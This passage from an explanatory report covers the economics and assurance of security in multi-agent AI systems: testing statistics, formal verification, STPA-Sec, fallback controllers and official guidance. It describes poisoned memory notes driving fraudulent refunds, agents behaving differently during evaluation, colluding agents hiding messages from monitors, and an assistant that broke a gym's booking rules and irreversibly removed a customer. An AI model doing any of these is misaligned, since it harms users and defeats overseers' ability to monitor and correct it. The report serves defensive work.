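A better-defended owner can be the better target if a successful attack would gain more. A 5 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 is worth more on average than a 20 per cent chance of gaining 100. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that owners spend too much on diverting attackers to other owners and too little on sharing signals that would help everyone detect attacks. So when attackers can choose their targets, the common claim that owners underinvest in security is too simple, because it is true of some kinds of spending and not others.

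Owners also seldom know their own risk. In the two-company example, a company that puts its chance of a direct breach at 0.18 instead of 0.2 will never protect, and one that puts it at 0.22 always will. An error that small removes the coordination problem, so nobody could use the model to set an exact fine or subsidy. Chan and colleagues note that the probability of an attack is hard to estimate because attacks are rare. Their model calculates that probability, but it requires figures for the owners' losses and the attacker's costs.

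### Experiments and real spending

In *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010), 95 students played a game with the same two equilibria for small amounts of money. In groups of seven, protection was the better choice on average only if at least five of the other six players also protected. Across all the versions tested, groups reached one of the equilibria in only about 3 per cent of the first 15 rounds. Players who hadn't protected were about 9 percentage points more likely to do so after a loss, but no more likely to do so after a round in which protection would have been the best response.

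Halving the price for everyone raised the share of players who protected by about 26 points. Shafran also tried targeted subsidies by assuming that two of the seven players always protected, which left five real players. The share rose by only about 6 points, which could be due to chance. But this was a weak test of tipping because each real player still needed three of the other four to protect.

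Random losses also seem to discourage cooperation. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) tested 520 people, mostly students, in repeated two-player games. Players invested in joint protection much more often when losses were certain than when they depended on chance. With random losses, players reacted to their own luck as well as to what their partner had done. Similarly, a company that has gone unprotected for years without a breach may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need protection.

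There is less evidence from real spending. Kunreuther and Heal cite Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt's 1998 study of LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it protects other people's cars too. In high-crime areas, an additional device brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, but its buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits. A visible alarm could instead divert thieves to other cars.

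This is good evidence that people can lack the incentive to buy protection that helps others, but car theft doesn't spread from one car to another. In a Kaspersky survey reported by Digit.fyi, 35 per cent of businesses regularly checked their contractors' cybersecurity. But Kaspersky sells security products, and the figure doesn't show whether companies spend less on protection because their partners do.

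### Agents that work across companies

Agents from different companies can infect one another much as the two companies in the example can. A retailer may screen web pages for planted instructions but accept whatever its supplier's agent sends, as airlines accepted transferred bags. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper on these difficulties, so it describes plausible attacks but doesn't measure how often they happen.

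Several of the seven challenges would weaken the remedies above. Agents may form temporary teams with unvetted agents, which makes entry rules hard to apply. Companies keep separate logs and often can't share them for legal reasons, so liability for a breach is hard to establish. The companies may have no authority they all trust to confirm identities. Even without an attack, an agent may withhold information because that suits its owner. If agents learn from one another's results, a corrupted reward at one company could gradually change how other companies' agents behave. Ko and colleagues want large-scale deployment to wait until there are basic defences against all seven challenges.

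Unlike the airlines, which had no time to inspect transferred bags, companies can screen what their partners' agents send. In the two-company example, suppose the protection that costs 190 also blocked a fifth of infections from the other company. It would then be worth 200 whatever the other company did, so the worse equilibrium would disappear. Even a poor filter could therefore change the incentives, provided attackers didn't learn to get around it.

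Liability and entry rules depend on knowing who is acting and with whose permission. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery for up to $500, and the freight agent asks a bank's agent to pay. The bank needs to know that the request began with the retailer and has a $500 limit. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) calls for a standard identity layer and for cryptographic limits on delegated rights, so that an agent can't gain extra permissions as a request passes along the chain.

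Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, doesn't guarantee this. According to *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), A2A leaves developers to establish identity and trust, and its security controls are only recommended or optional. A2A identifies only the immediate caller, so the bank's agent would see the freight company but not the retailer or the limit.

The technology already exists, but there is no common requirement to use it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signed tokens and certificates as ways to prove an agent's identity, along with decentralised identifiers for companies that share no trusted authority. While these remain optional, each company's choice affects the others, because a record of who authorised what is complete only if every company in the chain passes it on. If each of four companies does so independently 80 per cent of the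 time, only 41 per cent of records will be complete. The same coordination problem arises here, because a company has less reason to pay for the record if it expects a later one to drop it.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a test for any such system. Even if an attacker completely controls an agent's output, the agent must not be able to exceed the authority it received or use a stolen credential outside its own workload. It must also leave a record of who did what. Passing this test would limit the damage from a compromised agent, but an attacker could still misuse the agent's legitimate authority, such as by making a fraudulent payment of $500 in the delivery example.

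Strict controls can also shift losses onto people who aren't players in the game. In a scenario from *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), someone asks a personal assistant agent to rent a flat. Renters usually pay a holding deposit before sending the letting agency their identity, employment and financial details. A security monitor stops the task when the assistant tries to send these details to the agency's agent, because the rules on where the information may go forbid it. Both systems stay secure, but the user bears the loss from the failed rental. Making companies liable to one another for breaches wouldn't help the user, because no breach has occurred.

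## What can be assured about a system that keeps changing

Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. For a retailer whose AI customer-service agents can pay refunds, the claim might be that no customer's message can make the agents refund more than $100 without a person's approval. The agents learn from a shared memory, so the system running in June will differ slightly from the one the retailer tested in March.

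Testing, verification and monitoring each supply part of the evidence. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs, such as a thousand malicious messages, and checking the results. Formal verification means proving that a program or a model has a property in every case it allows. The retailer might prove that its payment software rejects every unapproved refund above $100. Monitoring means watching the system as it runs, for example with an alarm that sounds whenever a large refund goes out, though by then it may be too late to prevent the loss.

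An assurance case is a structured argument that uses such evidence to support the claim. The retailer's case would also have to show that the agents have no other way to pay and that an attacker can't forge an approval. If someone later lets the agents issue refunds as gift cards, the proof about the payment software is still correct but no longer supports the claim. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that most existing assurance methods suit AI systems that are short-lived and don't act on their own.

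### What a thousand clean runs show

Suppose the retailer runs the system 1,000 times without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The retailer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs without a failure, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million such runs. Even 0.3 per cent may be too high for a busy system, since it would allow 30 failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 conversations a day.

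The calculation assumes that future inputs resemble the tests, but an attacker chooses inputs that don't. Suppose one message in 100,000 makes the system fail. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen messages would miss all such messages 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. Testing with known attacks helps only until attackers tune new ones to the defence. Behzadan and Munir argue that no predefined list of attacks is enough for a complex adaptive system, because there will always be new vulnerabilities. They want designers to establish limits within which a system is guaranteed to stay secure.

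The calculation also holds only if the system stays the same. If the shared memory changes every night, the retailer needs another 1,000 clean runs each day to make the same claim about the new version. Learning can also make the runs depend on one another. Suppose the test has 20 sequences of 50 conversations, with the agents' memory carrying over within each sequence. One bad note could then affect dozens of conversations, so it is safer to count 20 sequences than 1,000 conversations. Twenty clean sequences show only that fewer than about 14 per cent of sequences contain a failure.

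Even the tested version may behave differently in use. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

### Chaos in a model of attack and defence

The retailer might hope to predict how the system will change instead of testing every version. Zheng, Lu and Xu (2015), in *Active Cyber Defense Dynamics Exhibiting Rich Phenomena*, found a limit to prediction in a mathematical model. An attacker spreads malware through a network, while the defender spreads programs that remove it. If B is the probability that a given computer is secure, it changes at the rate

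B′ = f × (1 − B) − g × B

Here f is the rate at which the defender cleans a compromised computer, and g is the rate at which the attacker compromises a secure one. Both depend on x, the share of the computer's neighbours that are secure.

In one of their examples, f = x² + x/2 and g = 1 − x. If every computer starts with the same probability of being secure, the equation becomes

B′ = B × (1 − B) × (B − 1/2)

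A network that starts 51 per cent secure becomes completely secure, but at 49 per cent it becomes completely compromised. A defender whose estimate could be wrong by two percentage points can't tell which will happen. However, cleaning a few computers by hand at the start could change the outcome.

Chaos is a harder problem. In a simulated network of 2,000 computers, Zheng and colleagues used f = 4x − 4x² and g = ν²(x − 1/2)², where ν sets the strength of the attack. When ν is 3, the network settles with 70 per cent of computers secure. Near 3.8, the share of secure computers starts to rise and fall in a cycle. This change in the kind of behaviour the system shows is called a bifurcation. Above 5, the model is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If errors doubled every day, an error of 0.1 percentage points would grow to nearly 13 points in a week. Measuring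 ten times more accurately would delay this by only about three days.

Changing the network can also cause chaos. In another simulation, the researchers removed the links that the attacker could use, 1 per cent at a time, and chaos appeared after they had removed more than 36 per cent. Removing these links made the system less predictable, even though cutting an attacker's links is normally a sensible precaution.

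None of this shows that real networks are chaotic. Zheng and colleagues chose f and g instead of measuring them, and left validation of the model to future work. The functions in the chaotic example also break the paper's conditions. An attack has to come from a compromised computer, so g should be zero when all of a computer's neighbours are secure, but in the example it is as high as when they are all compromised. The cleaning rate f is also zero when all the neighbours are secure, although that is when the most neighbours can help.

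Chaos would prevent a defender from forecasting which computers will be compromised next month, but it wouldn't rule out every guarantee, because some limits hold in every state the system can reach. Payment software that always rejects large refunds without approval does so whatever the agents have learned. The epidemic threshold with worst-case rates, described earlier, doesn't need a forecast either. Assurance for a changing system is therefore more reliable when it is based on limits like these than on predictions.

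### Formal verification

Model checking is a form of verification in which a program explores every state a model can reach. If a state breaks the required property, the program returns the steps that led to it.

Model checking has found attacks that experts had missed. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties confirm each other's identity. About 17 years later, Gavin Lowe discovered that a dishonest participant could impersonate one party to another by relaying messages between two sessions, and he used a model checker to find the attack automatically. Lowe corrected the protocol, checked a small system using the corrected version, and proved that if this small system was secure, so was a system of any size.

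Most multi-agent systems have no such proof, and the number of states grows too quickly to check them all, a problem called state explosion. If each agent has 10 possible states, five agents have 100,000 combinations and ten agents have 10 billion. A shared memory with 30 possible notes, each present or absent, multiplies that by about a billion.

If the ten agents are interchangeable, the model checker only has to track how many are in each state, which reduces the 10 billion combinations to 92,378. But agents stop being interchangeable once they learn different things from their own experience, and the model checker can then no longer use this shortcut.

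Nobody can list everything a language model might write. An engineer can instead verify the ordinary software that carries out the agents' requests, assuming that the agents may produce any output. For the retailer, this could prove that no output leads to a large refund without approval. The proof would still hold however much the agents learned, but it wouldn't show that the small refunds went to people who deserved them.

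### Simulation with many agents

Simulation can handle systems too large to verify, but it covers only some of the possible histories. An attack that works in a simulation proves that the model has a weakness. If no attack works, the search may have been too short. A harmful interaction that occurs on one simulated day in 10,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,000 days, unless the analyst searches for it.

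Behzadan and Munir point out that the analyst also has to decide how far ahead to trace the effects of a change. The simulated customer-service agent described earlier behaved stably until round 60 and then began giving unsafe answers, so it would have passed a 50-round test.

Researchers at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, argue that tests designed for single agents are not enough once agents coordinate, according to KBI.Media's *Research Identifies Emerging Risks When Businesses Deploy Multiple AI Agents*. The institute recommends testing in stages, starting with controlled simulation. Later stages can check whether the simulation left out something important, such as a tool that two agents can both change.

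### Hazards in the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. William Young and Leveson extended it to security as STPA-Sec. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, such as a supervisor agent pausing refunds, the analyst asks how it could cause harm.

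| How the action could cause harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when needed | The supervisor lets refunds continue during an attack |
| The controller takes it when it causes harm | A false alarm stops refunds during a busy sale |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pause begins after the money has gone |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Refunds resume before anyone removes a poisoned note |

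The analyst then asks how an attacker could cause each case. For example, an attacker might split one large theft into many small refunds so that the supervisor's reports look normal. The retailer might respond by reporting each customer's total refunds. This requirement applies to the whole system, and tests of the supervisor alone could easily miss it.

In 2016, Christoph Schmittner and colleagues applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid vehicle. They found limitations in how the method handled security alongside safety, and proposed improvements. Their study is a useful trial of the method, but it doesn't show how many real attacks the resulting requirements would prevent.

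STPA-Sec produces a list of dangerous situations and requirements, not a proof or a failure rate. It depends on an accurate picture of who controls what. If agents can create other agents or choose new tools, the analyst has to either repeat the analysis when the control structure changes or forbid changes that the analysis didn't consider.

### A simple controller that takes over

Another method is to let a complex controller run the system, with a simple, trusted one as a backup. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture is a well-known example. The system has to switch controllers while the simple one can still keep it safe.

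The automatic ground-avoidance system on F-16 fighter jets works this way. It intervenes only when the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which a recovery manoeuvre would work. In 2016 it pulled up a jet over Arizona after the trainee pilot had lost consciousness. In that case the system took over from a person, but the same arrangement can protect against software that nobody fully trusts.

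Suppose the retailer can afford to lose at most $10,000 a day, its agents can pay out at most $2,000 a minute, and a simple program checks the total once a minute. The program has to stop payments once the total reaches $8,000. If the threshold were $9,000, the total could reach almost $11,000 before the next check. The program works the same way whatever the agents' reasons for paying, so their learning doesn't affect it.

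The limit has to apply to the whole system, because ten teams of agents, each with its own $10,000 limit, could lose $100,000 between them. The method also needs a safe state to fall back on. Stopping refunds for an hour is usually tolerable, but stopping a hospital's medicine orders may not be.

### Assurance cases and approvals that allow for change

ENTRUST, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2017, updates an assurance case while the software runs. Engineers write most of the argument in advance and leave gaps for evidence about the current configuration. When conditions change, the software checks models of the available configurations, switches to one that meets its requirements, and adds the results to the argument. The researchers tested ENTRUST on a simulated underwater vehicle whose sensors could fail and on a currency-trading system.

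This works for choices between configurations that engineers have modelled. A lesson that an agent writes into its memory is harder to model, because its effect depends on which other notes the agent retrieves with it. An attacker who corrupts the measurements could also make the assurance case show no problem when there is one.

Pre-approved change plans limit how a system can change. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again for each one. In February 2020 the agency authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan.

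The retailer could write a similar plan for its agents. It might let them learn which explanations customers find clear, but not let them change the refund limit. Each night's new notes would have to pass security tests before the agents could use them. The plan should also limit the total change from a trusted version, as in the earlier rollback example.

### What 44 evaluations measured

All of these methods need evidence about how groups of agents fail. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems, and found that many didn't isolate the effect of interaction. Twenty-one tested attacks that could also be tried on a single agent, but only six made that comparison. In 36 works, the test required keeping the group together, but only 12 of these varied the relation under study, for example by removing a communication link.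 The attacks in the remaining works may well depend on interaction, but the tests can't show that they do.

The results are also hard to compare because the thirteen works that calculated an "attack success rate" didn't all count the same thing. Suppose an attack compromises one of five agents in 6 out of 10 runs. The success rate is 60 per cent per run but 12 per cent per agent. If six of the 200 messages the agents exchanged carried out the attack, the rate is 3 per cent per message. Yang and colleagues want researchers to put the unit in the name of the measure and to report separately how well the system does its ordinary work.

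Detailed records don't necessarily explain a failure. Twenty works recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one of these reconstructed which events depended on which. A trace may show that an agent read a malicious note and then made a payment, even if it would have made the payment anyway. Replaying the run without the note would help show whether the note caused the payment.

The largest gap concerns open systems, where agents from different owners come and go. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 works. The other two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator. There is therefore little evidence about how well systems admit unknown agents, adjust their trust in them or remove their access. The retailer can't predict from a good result in a closed test what will happen when its agents start dealing with unknown ones.

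### Describing a defence in five parts

Yang and colleagues also propose a defence contract, a standard description of what a defence does and what it relies on. The table shows the contract for a filter that screens notes before the retailer's agents store them.

| Part | Question | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | Which route to harm should the defence block? | A customer's message becomes a note, which leads to a refund |
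| Observation | What can the defence see? | Each new note, but not how agents will later combine notes |
| Intervention | What can it change, and when? | It can reject a note before storage |
| Trust boundary | What has to remain trustworthy? | The filter, the memory software and the rule that every note passes through the filter |
| Recovery | What can the owner repair if the defence fails? | Very little, unless the system records what each note influenced |

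The description makes gaps easier to see. If an attacker can also cause a refund through a message from a supplier's agent, the filter does not block that route. If an engineer adds a faster way to write to the memory, some notes may bypass the filter. An assurance case can treat each answer as an assumption to recheck after a change.

Recovery requires more than stopping an attack. Suppose an attacker plants a note on Monday. By Wednesday the agents have written four more notes based on it, paid 12 refunds and given a new agent permission to pay refunds. Deleting the first note leaves all of this in place. The retailer has to find the later notes, revoke the permission, try to get the money back, and check that its original claim holds again.

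Some actions can't be undone. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this.

Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Experimental design may be part of the reason. If a test ends when the attack succeeds and every agent is reset for the next run, there is nothing to repair. Recovery also requires a record of which events depended on which, and the audit found that such records are rare.

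### Trade-offs

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues distinguish trade-offs between security and usefulness from trade-offs between different security goals. Checking interactions can make a team of agents much less useful because the agents interact so often. The filter in Paul and Nandy's financial pipeline, described earlier, wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of what it checked. If a legitimate task needed 20 such checks and the errors were independent, 37 per cent of tasks would set off at least one false alarm. To keep that share below 5 per cent, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.26 per cent of items, and loosening it that much would probably let more attacks through.

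Limits on what agents can do also make them less useful, as CaMeL's effect on task success showed. This effect can be small if the limit matches the job. If only 1 per cent of refunds exceed $100, requiring approval for them delays few customers and caps the loss from each mistake.

Security goals can also conflict. A central monitor that sees every message can detect an attack that no single agent would notice, but an attacker who breaks into the monitor can read them all. A controller that stops payments protects the retailer's money, but an attacker who can trigger it can deny refunds to everyone. The retailer has to decide which loss is worse before choosing the rule.

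Identity systems give agents cryptographic keys to prove who sent a message, which makes impersonation harder. But Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that colluding agents could use the same keys to authenticate messages hidden in ordinary text. They also describe a recent scheme that lets agents covertly agree on secret keys without an identity system, so withholding keys wouldn't reliably prevent this. Monitoring may never reveal this kind of collusion, so they recommend designs that limit how much harm undetected threats can do.

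### What official bodies had asked for by late 2026

On 1 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the most detailed official advice, joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

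They recommend deploying agents with little autonomy at first and expanding it only as continuous evaluation supports this. Agents should stop and refer uncertain cases to people, and their owners should be able to return them to an earlier version. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and the system should refuse access to any agent missing from a trusted register. Agents shouldn't be able to alter the logs or extend their own privileges.

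The agencies also recommend tests designed for groups, such as multi-agent red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. They name STPA-Sec as a way to find risks that arise between components. But they say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Until methods improve, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

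The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve them when the stakes are high. Because agents often share errors, as described earlier, approval by several agents can give less protection than the same number of independent checks would.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested live monitoring, logs and ways to halt agents. In August Reid and colleagues published a report for the Australian government that makes no policy recommendations but describes three kinds of deployment. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In the second, several organisations share rules, but none can change the whole system alone. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation's controls reach less of the system at each step, so an assurance case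 that works inside one company can't simply be extended to the other two kinds of deployment.

For agents that connect to anonymous people, services or other agents, the National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises businesses to assume that their agent might be attacked or manipulated, to limit what it can reach inside the organisation, and to use agreed standards for connections.

The US standards agency NIST was still preparing its own guidance, a planned set of "control overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses. One will cover multi-agent systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for multi-agent systems. The October update mainly changed the project's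 name, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".
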